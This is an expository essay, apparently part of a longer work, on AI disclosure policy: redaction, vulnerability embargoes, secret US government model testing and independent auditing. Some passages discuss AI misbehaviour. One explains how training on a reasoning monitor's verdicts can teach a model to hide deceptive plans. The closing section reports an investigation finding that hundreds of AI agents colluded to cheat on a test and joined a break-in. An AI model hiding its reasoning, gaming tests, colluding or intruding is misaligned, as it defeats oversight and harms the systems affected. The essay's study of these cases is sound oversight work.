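When a trade secret is disclosed, the company itself bears most of the loss. A trade secret is information that is worth money because competitors don't have it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Its value usually fades as competitors catch up, so the company rarely needs to keep it secret permanently.

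Test transcripts and incident logs contain whatever users typed, which can include personal data. The company shouldn't publish that data, but it can nearly always publish the finding without identifying anyone, for example "The model gave dangerous medical advice in 14 of 2,000 conversations."

The last reason to withhold information is embarrassment. A failed test or an ignored warning makes a company look bad and may end up in a lawsuit, as happened to OpenAI in California. This is a fair argument for treating companies that report early more gently, but not a good one for secrecy, because the embarrassing facts are often the ones readers most need.

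One document can involve all four. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a customer's system. The internal report contains the exact attack, a description of the company's agent software, the names of the customer's staff, and an email in which a manager dismissed a warning. Marking the whole report as security-sensitive would protect the email too. The company can instead go through the report line by line, remove the attack, the software description and the names, and still hand over the email, which is probably what a regulator most wants to see.

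A useful check is whether the organisation would publish the same kind of information if the news were good, or did so last year.

Governments have the same temptation. In August 2026 two members of Congress demanded to know why the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office had removed all its public reports from its website, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). A defence official said foreign adversaries could use AI to turn the reports into detailed profiles of American military weaknesses. That is a reasonable worry, since documents that are harmless separately can be harmful together, and AI makes them easier to combine. But the law requires the office to put its annual reports online, and some of the material had been public for years, so any serious adversary would have copied it by now. The Defense Secretary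 had also ordered cuts that removed about 74% of the office's staff, which made critics suspect that he simply wanted less oversight. The official's argument might justify leaving details out of new reports, but it is a much weaker reason for taking down old ones.

### Five questions for each item

Someone deciding whether to release a piece of information can ask:

1. Who could misuse it, and what could they do that they can't do now?
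2. Could they find it anyway, and how soon?
3. Can anyone repair the flaw it reveals?
4. What does the recipient lose without it?
5. Would a summary do?

The answers below are judgements about typical cases.

| Item | Who could misuse it | Could they find it anyway? | Is there a repair? | What the reader loses without it | Would a summary do? | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
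| Benchmark score | Hardly anyone, though it may tell a thief which model to steal | Yes, by testing the released model | Nothing to repair | The main evidence of what the model can do | It already is one | Publish |
| Dangerous-biology test item, with the answer | Someone trying to make a weapon | Parts of it, with skill and time | No | A way to judge whether the test is hard and relevant | Yes: the topic, experts' scores and a harmless sample | Withhold, but show it to vetted reviewers |
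| Unpatched flaw | Criminals and spies | Often, and sooner with AI | Usually | The chance to protect themselves | For a while: the product, the severity and a workaround | Tell the maintainer now, and the public later |
| How a company protects its model weights | Thieves, including dishonest staff | Some of it | Partly | A reason to believe the weights are safe | Yes: who tried to steal them, and how far they got | Publish a summary, and give an auditor the rest |
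| Training method | Mostly competitors | Often within a year or two | Usually nothing to repair | The means to repeat or criticise the work | Usually | Withhold for a time, unless a safety claim depends on it |

Publishing the biology item would also risk spoiling the test for later models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. Scale AI, a company, developed it with the US government's testing centre and evaluated roughly 30 models, the best of which were right about 67% of the time. Scale reports the scores but withholds the data to avoid spoiling the test for later models.

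Secret tests also make results harder for readers to check. The testing centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reported in May 2026 that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models and that the gap was growing. In its own report, DeepSeek had rated the model roughly level with much newer American ones. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* pointed out that an independent index showed the gap holding fairly steady. The three assessments used different tests, so each could be right about what it measured, but CAISI relied partly on private tests that outsiders can't inspect to find out why the results differ. A secret test therefore needs at least one independent reviewer who has seen the questions and can vouch for them in public.

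The case for keeping a training method secret is weaker when a safety claim depends on it. For example, a company might say that its monitor, which reads the model's written reasoning, found no sign of deception. If the company also used the monitor's verdicts to train the model, the model may have learned to keep deceptive plans out of its reasoning, and the clean result is much weaker evidence that the model isn't deceptive. People judging the claim therefore need to know whether the verdicts affected training, and the company could tell them while keeping nearly all of its method secret.

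### The case against security by obscurity

The table assumes that secrecy provides protection, which computer security experts have long doubted. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) traces this scepticism to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher system must not depend on secrecy, and that the enemy should be able to steal it without causing trouble. The users keep a key secret instead, because they can replace a leaked key more easily than the whole design.

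Hall and colleagues concede that hiding a design helps a little, since an attacker first has to work out how the system operates, but they object to relying on it. The secret may get out, and until it does the owner has a false sense of security. Hiding a flaw also leaves it in place for someone else to find. Other designers can't learn from a flaw that is kept secret, so they go on making the same mistake.

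How long a flaw stays hidden depends on how hard people look for it. If attackers have a 5% chance each month of finding a flaw on their own, there is a 71% chance that they will have found it after two years (1 − 0.95²⁴). If AI tools double the monthly chance to 10%, the figure rises to 92%. These numbers are invented, but it seems clear enough that better AI makes it riskier to leave a flaw unrepaired and hope that nobody notices.

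Openness also has a good record. The US standards agency NIST chooses new encryption methods through public competitions. Entrants must publish a full description of their method, and anyone can try to break it. Companies then use the winning methods inside products whose overall design they keep secret. This mix of public methods and secret designs is roughly the right model for protecting AI weights too, and Hall and colleagues don't ask for disclosure of every detail. A company can say which encryption it uses and what its guards are supposed to stop without publishing a map of the building.

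They also recommend saying what a system does *not* protect against, which they find AI researchers have explored less thoroughly than positive guarantees. A developer might write, "Our filters are meant to stop ordinary users. We haven't tested them against someone who can retrain the model." The second sentence could alert customers to a risk they hadn't considered. Company lawyers may want to cut it because it hints at a line of attack, but any competent attacker would think of retraining anyway.

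Hall and colleagues cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's warning that open code improves security only if people study it and developers fix bugs promptly. Otherwise, openness helps only attackers.

AI systems vary a lot in how easily a weakness can be fixed after it is disclosed. A company that runs a model on its own servers can often block a new attack within days, although a determined attacker may find a variation. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, nobody can make them install a safer version. Disclosing dangerous biological knowledge is worse still, because a software update can't protect people from a pathogen. Openness is therefore a strong default for attacks on models that companies host themselves, but a poor one for dangerous biological knowledge.

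### When flaws arrive faster than repairs

The usual compromise for software flaws is *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*. The person who finds a flaw privately tells whoever can repair it, with enough detail to reproduce the problem, and they agree on a publication date. The maintainer releases a repaired version, and a public account follows so that users know why they should install it. If the maintainer does nothing, the finder publishes anyway after a set time, often about 90 days.

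The deadline exists because a maintainer without one may never fix the flaw. Some researchers used to prefer *full disclosure*, telling everyone at once, for much the same reason. This pressures the maintainer, but it also lets attackers exploit the flaw before users have a fix to install.

The compromise depends on maintainers being able to keep up, and in 2026 AI started finding flaws much faster than people could repair them. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws its models find. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. About 4% of the total had a recorded fix, and thousands of flaws were still waiting for one. The 4% figure probably makes the repair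 effort look worse than it is, because some reports may have been recent, maintainers may reject others, and a repair can take a while to show up in a ledger.

A fixed deadline can harm users when a finder reports flaws faster than maintainers can repair them. A small volunteer project that can repair four flaws a week will fix about 52 in 90 days. If someone sends it 200 reports at once, about 148 flaws will still be open at the deadline, and publishing them would expose users to attack because of a backlog that the finder created. The finder would do better to send the most dangerous flaws first, include a tested repair with each, and start the deadline for the next batch when the maintainers have time to work on it.

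But long delays also give attackers more time to find the flaw themselves. At the invented 5% monthly chance used earlier, attackers have a 14% chance of finding a given flaw during a three-month embargo. At 10% a month, the chance is 27%. The only really good solution is to repair flaws faster, and companies that sell AI for finding bugs are well placed to pay for some of that work.

News of a flaw can also leak during an embargo. In October 2026, security researchers used OpenAI and Google models to audit PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites, and found two critical flaws. They reported the flaws to the PHP developers, who released emergency fixes on 21 October, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). But word had leaked before the fixes were ready. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that many people feared attackers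 with AI would outpace the repairs, and that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). This was better than people feared, but it is only one case, and the sites that cut off access may have escaped partly for that reason.

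Releasing a fix for open-source software discloses the flaw, even if nothing has leaked. Anyone can find the flaw by comparing the new code with the old, and AI makes this quick. The most dangerous period therefore often starts when the fix comes out and lasts until users have installed it. Maintainers of widely used software should have a short public notice ready from the first day of an embargo, with a workaround that doesn't reveal the flaw. If the flaw leaks before the embargo ends, staying silent mainly keeps the notice from the people who need it.

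### Tiers and redactions

*Tiered disclosure* gives different parties different amounts of detail at the same time, whereas coordinated disclosure staggers information over time. If a tester finds a way past a model's safeguards, the developer needs the exact prompts. Other developers need the general technique so they can try it on their own models. A regulator needs to know how often the attack worked, how much harm it could do and when a repair is due. Customers need to know which versions are affected and what to do in the meantime. The public usually needs only the nature of the problem and the date of the repair.

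Tiered disclosure can fail in a few ways. The full version may leak, so few people should have access to it. People who need the information may not be in any tier. The public summary may also be more favourable than the full report. Someone outside the organisation who has read both can help guard against this by stating publicly that the summary supports the same conclusion.

California's SB 53 lets developers redact the documents it requires them to publish when this is necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and keep the removed text for five years. Avoiding embarrassment is not a permitted reason. Personal data is covered only by the allowance for complying with other laws, such as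 privacy statutes.

Readers learn almost nothing from a notice such as "We have removed some material for security reasons." A better notice might read: "We removed two pages on how our filter recognises requests about toxins, because they would help people avoid it. The pages include the results of 400 test requests, which we summarise above. An outside evaluator has read the full version." Readers still can't check the two pages, but they know what kind of evidence is missing and who has seen it.

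The rule has a loophole, since a company can say that even describing the redaction would be dangerous. The law also doesn't require anyone to approve redactions beforehand. The five-year requirement partly makes up for this. If the attorney general later obtains the full text and finds that a redaction labeled "cybersecurity" hid a warning the company ignored, the company will have to justify the redaction.

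### Washington's secret tests

SB 53 binds developers, but nothing like it covers the federal government, which in 2026 withdrew a good deal of information about how it tests AI models.

On 5 May CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. The centre said it had already completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, and that developers often gave it versions with reduced safeguards or none. Edwards (2026) reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that the agreements also support testing in classified environments.

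The announcement then disappeared from the official website. White House officials told CAISI to remove it, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal story. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* adds that CAISI's parent department, Commerce, gave no explanation. The removal seems to have done little for security, since the text had already gone out on a press-release service, where anyone can still read it, and contains nothing that would help an attacker.

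President Trump's executive order of 2 June was a bigger change. It told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The same agencies decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers, so in principle a company might not learn how the government rated its model.

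A week later, the Journal reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented the order, though it could continue testing internally. The report relied on unnamed sources, and the White House statement it quoted neither confirmed nor denied the instruction.

The order also called for a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release. At a meeting on 4 August, officials showed a draft to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, but the White House had no plans to publish it, according to *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Axios' *Scoop* nonetheless reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either.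 It leaves out open models. During the 30-day review, the government would keep the models in high-security environments, limit which employees could use them and log who did. Companies that weren't invited to the meeting still didn't know what the framework contained.

### The case for secrecy, and two objections

The halt came as officials were increasingly worried that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The administration hasn't explained the security case for withholding results in much detail, but there is a decent one. Realistic hacking tests contain realistic attacks, which others could copy if the tests were published. From a high score for an unreleased model, tested with its safeguards off, a foreign spy agency could learn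 which company to steal from and roughly when. Developers who know the exact passing mark can adjust a model until it scores just below it. Companies may also share more in a voluntary scheme if they know the results will stay private.

Security may not have been the only motive. The Journal reported that some officials saw the halt as an attempt by Cairncross and allies to gain more say over testing, and some thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Forlini notes that it was unclear whether the White House kept the framework private to protect national security or to avoid comments from outside experts.

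Ted Budd, a Republican senator, raised a fairly mild objection in a letter of 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He accepted the need to protect critical infrastructure and praised the NSA's expertise, but argued that published findings help other researchers and that CAISI's public reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models help American businesses avoid unsafe products. He asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". This is hard to argue with, because a business can't avoid a flaw that only the NSA knows about.

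The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected more strongly. In *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, Londoño (2026) argues that government evaluations are meant to give people a second opinion on companies' safety claims. If the government publishes neither the criteria nor the results, people have to trust its word as well as the company's. They may suspect that a model was approved because the company has friends in the White House, or blocked because it has enemies there. Londoño accepts that details useful for a cyberattack should stay secret, but wants the restrictions to be narrow.

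The suspicion is plausible. In June the government used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market temporarily. Transformer reports that CAISI appears to have tested the model days earlier, but that its evaluations seem to have had little influence on the decision. The public has no good way to judge whether the decision was right.

Londoño goes too far in concluding that a framework that raises more questions than it answers is worse than none. A secret test can still find a dangerous flaw, which the developer can fix before release. That protects people who never hear about the test. But such a test gives the public very little reason to trust the model, and officials shouldn't expect it to.

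### What the government could have published

The same five questions work for the government's tests. Most of the framework looks safe to publish:

| Item | Publish? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Definition of a covered model | Yes | Companies need it to know whether the framework applies to them |
| What the review looks for | In outline | "Can it take over a well-defended network without help?" is no use to an attacker |
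| Exact tasks and passing marks | No | They could teach attacks or let developers aim just below the mark |
| Agencies that take part | Yes | The public needs to know who is responsible |
| Partners with early access | The rules for choosing them now, the names after release | A list of who holds an unreleased model is also a list of places to steal it from |
| Models reviewed, with dates | After release | By then the review no longer points thieves to a secret model |
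| Overall result and main doubts | After release, once someone has repaired the serious flaws | This is the second opinion that people want |
| How the government stores the models | In summary | People need to know that safeguards exist, but not where the cameras are |

Londoño wants the trusted partners' names to be public and seems to see no risk in that. The delay in the table is a compromise that would still let journalists find out later whether the president's friends got early access.

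The definition of "state-of-the-art" is the hardest omission to defend. If Axios is right that the framework never clearly defines the term, there is no precise threshold to protect. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic already publish thresholds for dangerous capabilities in their safety frameworks, and nobody has shown that this helped an attacker.

Secrecy about the criteria would be even harder to justify if the reviews became compulsory, because companies could no longer turn down a review whose criteria they didn't know. A bill introduced on 10 November by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Developers would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations to release a model.

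Britain shows that a security-minded government can publish quite a lot. On 1 December its AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra, had taken over a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median cost of a successful run as $168 for the newer model and $429 for the older one. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the network's security design and published advice to British organisations alongside the results.

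The British report also gave reasons to interpret its results cautiously. The testers had disabled the models' safeguards, no human or AI defenders responded to the attack, and one important Windows protection was off. A mistake in the network's router also gave the models a better starting position than the institute intended. Disclosing that mistake is a bit embarrassing for the institute, but a reader who didn't know about it would overestimate what the models can do. The NCSC said the test did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

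The report may have helped attackers slightly by revealing which model to use. But they could probably have guessed that the newest one was the best, and the versions on sale have safeguards. Defenders learned that such an attack might soon cost less than hiring a consultant for a day, which is a good reason to review their budgets.

### Has publication resumed?

The halt was partial as of early December 2026, and it had gaps almost from the start. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report on a Chinese open-weight model, is dated 8 July but includes a market value from 17 July, so it presumably came out at least nine days after its cover date. On 23 July, the British institute and CAISI released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), about another Chinese model.

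Both documents handle secrecy fairly sensibly. In the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI published its scores with margins of error and described its private test of 30 malicious hacking requests without printing them. It said less about its private biology test, but explained that the test measures whether a model answers and in how much detail, not whether the answers are correct. The Kimi K3 assessment explains that the testers could run only some of their hacking tests and that the simulated network had no active defenders.

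Publishing both reports also let readers compare them. On the hacking test ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, give or take about a point, in the first report and 24% in the second. The difference is small and may come from a change in the setup, but nobody outside the government could have asked about it if either report had stayed secret.

The GLM-5.2 report also included American models for comparison. On ExploitBench, with the developers' outer layer of safeguards switched off, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2%, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 38.1%. So in July the government was willing to publish American models' hacking scores, at least when they made a Chinese model look weaker. That makes it hard to argue now that such scores are too dangerous to release.

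After that, the model assessments seem to have stopped. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) said in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. The claim about research is a little too broad, because the centre has published guidance since the summer. Two former officials told the AP that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. By then the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after the president's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence".

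On 16 October the centre joined the NSA and CISA in issuing ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing. The last is for developers to share details with the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. This is good advice, but it would be more persuasive if the White House had published its own framework. The centre has also released a draft on measuring how much AI helps people with difficult tasks, and NIST, its parent agency, is taking comments until 22 February 2027.

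NIST's list of updates shows no model assessment after Kimi K3, but this doesn't prove there were none, because the list omits the GLM-5.2 report. The centre's own page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still featured that report in November. The page still assigns the centre to lead unclassified evaluations, so its mandate includes work it could publish.

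The choice of models matters as much as the number of reports. Both July assessments are about Chinese models, as are the two earlier ones that Budd's letter cites. Each may be accurate, and the GLM-5.2 report was quite fair, saying that the model was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. But if the government publishes full reports only on Chinese models, readers will learn little about the weaknesses of American ones. A full report on an American model, including the tests it failed, would be better evidence that publication has resumed than more guidance for developers would be.

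## Giving evaluators and auditors access

Evidence a company keeps confidential can still be useful to the public if someone independent has seen it. Shareholders rarely read a company's ledgers, for example, but they invest partly on the basis of a signed opinion from an accountant who has. In AI, an *independent evaluator* is an outside body that tests a model or examines a developer's practices and reaches its own conclusions. It reviews the confidential material and shares its conclusions with the public.

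The public then has to trust that the evaluator was competent, saw the material that mattered and would have published a bad result. That is usually easier than taking the developer's word, because the evaluator has less to gain from a good result.

Doubt about the evaluator still makes a pass weaker evidence of safety. Take the strict test from the worked example, which 95% of safe models and 10% of unsafe ones pass. A pass raised the reader's confidence that the model was safe from 80% to about 97%. Suppose an outside auditor runs the test, and the reader thinks there is a one in four chance that the auditor is *captured*, meaning so dependent on the company that it would pass anything. Out of 1,000 models, 770 safe ones and 65 unsafe ones would pass, so the reader should be only 92% sure that a model with a pass is safe. The chance that it is unsafe has tripled, from under 3% to nearly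 8%.

A failing result doesn't lose value in this way. A captured auditor of this kind never fails anyone, so a reader who sees a failure knows that the auditor was honest.

### What an audit should cover

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside experts use confidential information to check a developer's safety and security claims and compare its practices with accepted standards. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Several contributors work for organisations that might do such audits, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have some stake in the proposal. Miles Brundage also led the 2020 paper on verifiable claims.

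The proposal's most important recommendation is to audit the whole company, because an accurate audit of one model can still give a misleading picture of the risk. The public chatbot may be well guarded while engineers use an internal version with far more permissions. The company may add a tool or loosen a filter soon after the test. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still help with it when other software splits the job into small steps. A company can also protect its public service but leave the model's weights exposed. At least two frontier developers have had AI research stolen, according to Brundage and colleagues.

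The auditors would therefore examine the models and the software around them, the computing hardware, and how the company makes decisions. They would count the hardware because training a large model uses a lot of it. If a company can't account for a big share of its chips' time, it either doesn't understand its own activities or is hiding a training run.

### Four levels of assurance

"Audited" can mean anything from two weeks of questions put to a chatbot to years of inspections. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that readers know how much an auditor was in a position to find:

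| Level | Time and access | What it can find | What it can miss | Rough cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of the model, with safeguards on and off; a few internal documents | Dangerous skills that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in the paperwork | Skills that take expert coaxing; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
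| AAL-2, moderate | Months; a partial view of the model's inner workings; samples of logs; safety documents; interviews with staff | Sloppy practice; cherry-picked test results | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to every model, and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that tampers with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
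| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; surprise inspections; several independent teams; records that reveal tampering | Deliberate cheating, including small hidden training runs | Tricks that nobody has thought of yet | Several million dollars a year |

The paper describes its cost figures as very uncertain. In January 2026, it put AAL-1 at the peak of current practice and recommended it as the minimum for frontier AI, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible, but the paper estimated that they might become so in early and late 2027, respectively, if serious investment began soon.

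For most readers, the step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters most. An AAL-1 auditor largely relies on what the company says about anything the auditor can't see, while an AAL-2 auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests and checks that the model it examined is the one customers get. These checks would catch a good deal of selective publication, as well as the confusion over versions that makes some system cards hard to interpret. Cost is a poor reason for a large developer to stop at AAL-1, since $1 million is a tiny share of its revenue, but secrecy is a more serious obstacle.

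### Keeping each other's secrets

The company worries that an evaluator will leak its methods. The evaluator wants to keep its test questions secret, because a company that sees them could train its next model on them. Each side needs information that the other wants to keep private, which *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) calls a "mutual privacy problem."

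Sealed computing environments may eventually solve much of this. Both sides could put their secrets into one, and it would run the test and release only the result. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a version with the software group OpenMined, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

For now, evaluators mostly rely on methods that other industries already use. When one company considers buying another, a "clean team" may read the confidential files but stay out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. An AI developer can similarly have auditors work on its premises or on monitored laptops, and divide the work so that few of them see everything. The auditors sign confidentiality agreements that carry penalties for breaches.

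Evaluators also need to protect confidential information and be open about their own security incidents. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to closed off even from most of its own staff. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key for using public models earlier in the year and had later probed its systems. It believed they had reached nothing sensitive. A developer would be right to ask about such incidents before sharing more, and an evaluator that reports them unprompted provides some of that information in advance.

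### Terms to settle beforehand

An evaluator and a developer should agree on their terms before either knows the results, because a bad finding would change how both sides view every clause.

The scope of an evaluation should list what is excluded and why. Evaluators should be able to widen it, since they may discover only halfway through where the problem lies. They should also choose their own methods and pass marks, because if the company chooses them, the evaluator can only confirm that the company met its own standard.

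Problems with access can arise after the contract is signed, when a document turns out to be unavailable or a staff member is always busy. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. Under this rule, a company can't improve its report by withholding information.

Evaluators often get too little time, and a clean result from a short test is especially weak evidence. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio agreed to five business days to test OpenAI's Astra model before release and narrowed its assessment to fit, but then got only four. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research,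 which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice.

An auditor's pay should never depend on the result of the audit. Even then, an auditor who hopes for another contract next year has a reason to be lenient this year. In other industries, regulators start to worry when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. That is hard to avoid with so few frontier developers. An auditor with five equal clients and no other work gets 20% of its fees from each. One alternative would be for all large developers to pay into a common fund and for someone else to choose the auditors.

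METR takes no payment from AI companies for its assessments, and in August it reported about $71 million in funding commitments over the previous six months. But it still needs the companies to give it access. NPR quotes METR's admission that access to unreleased models and free computing "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies."

Conflicts of interest are hard to eliminate, because most people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them or know people who work there. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people on one evaluation had close personal relationships with other company staff. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, but would let recent employees help with narrow technical questions if the audit report discloses their involvement.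 This seems a sensible compromise because the field is so small.

Conflicts of interest from business ties are easier to avoid, so there is less excuse for them. In September, Anthropic chose Faculty, the AI arm of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first *embedded* evaluator, one that works inside the company with access like an employee's. Accenture also has a deal with Anthropic to promote the lab's AI tools to businesses. Neither company mentioned the possible conflict in its press release.

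The hardest terms to settle concern the final report. A company should be able to correct errors before publication, but a columnist in the Financial Express notes that correcting facts is not editorial control. The columnist suggests that an independent reviewer with security expertise decide what to remove from the public version and record the reasons. METR (2026) provides a weaker version of this check in its March 2026 review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by a model. Anthropic made the redactions itself, but METR read the full text and judged, among other things, whether it agreed with the company's stated reasons for them.

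### Who has the last word?

In September 2026 the two best-known developers seemed to agree that outside evaluators should decide how to report their key findings. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish these "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence".

In October Reuters reported, citing two unnamed people with knowledge of the talks, that both companies were still privately seeking strict editorial control on the 5th of that month. They feared that embedded evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. To prevent leaks, the two sides discussed having company staff watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

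The second idea seems reasonable. The first would make it much harder for an employee to tell an evaluator anything awkward.

Anthropic replied that the report didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while those firms learned how its models operated. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

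So Anthropic confirmed part of the story, and OpenAI denied less than it seemed to. If the company decides what counts as confidential, a right to redact can give it much of the control that a right to approve would. Reuters had seen a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. A person with knowledge of past dealings said the information companies most want to protect can be what shows how risky a model is.

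More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter asking that evaluators have control over findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

Anthropic's terms became clearer on 15 October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't access customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or the company's practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction but can't reveal the redacted content.

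METR is on the highest of three tiers. Evaluators on the middle tier see less but can also publish without approval, again subject to redactions they can dispute. Those on the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is on the lowest tier for now.

The right to dispute a redaction in public is probably the best part of this arrangement, because it lets readers know that someone who has seen the withheld material thinks it should be published. The lowest tier is much weaker. Anthropic can defend it as a trial period, but readers have no track record by which to judge a new evaluator, and because of the approval rule they can't tell whether an unfavourable report could have been published.

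### Six days at OpenAI

METR had worked under looser terms a few months earlier, when OpenAI invited it to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They concluded that hundreds of AI agents had taken part in the attack, mostly in a joint effort to cheat on a test.

The terms are unusually easy to study because OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists seven questions that METR and OpenAI agreed to on 29 July. Six resemble questions METR had already recommended for such investigations. The seventh, which OpenAI requested, was whether the design of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. That question is fair, but the answer could also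 shift some blame away from the company.

OpenAI also chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July. The scope excluded earlier misbehaviour during training and the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. It also excluded the quality of the company's safeguards, of its own investigation and of its plans to fix things.

The investigators took no payment, but they used roughly $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models, which they needed to get through the transcripts. That is as much as Brundage and colleagues expect a whole AAL-1 audit to cost, so an evaluator without rich donors could hardly have turned the credits down.

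The day before the two sides agreed on the questions, METR had published its views on what a thorough investigation needs. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises them, which makes it possible to compare the two:

| What METR wanted for a thorough investigation | What it got |
| --- | --- |
| To run every model involved | Not the main one, which OpenAI had shut away from its own researchers too |
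| Complete transcripts, or the means to reconstruct events | About 285 selected transcripts at first, and about 1,300 by the third visit |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers, in some depth |
| To search the training data for causes | No; how training had produced the behaviour was outside the scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

The second row shows why evaluators should be able to come back. The first transcripts came from OpenAI's own search for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps in an early draft, OpenAI invited them back and gave them a broader set. They then took 100 of the agents' messages at random, looked for the transcript in which each had been written, and estimated that agents in their collection had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. Other auditors should copy this method, because a company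 that wanted to hide something would have to remove it from both the messages and the transcripts.

The investigators couldn't read everything themselves, which remained a weakness. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken a small part in the attack. They acknowledged that it made mistakes and that they might not have noticed if it had lied.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30, down from more than 100 in the private version, so the report paraphrases others. OpenAI also cut some background on how the main model was trained. The report states at the start that, except where noted, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions."

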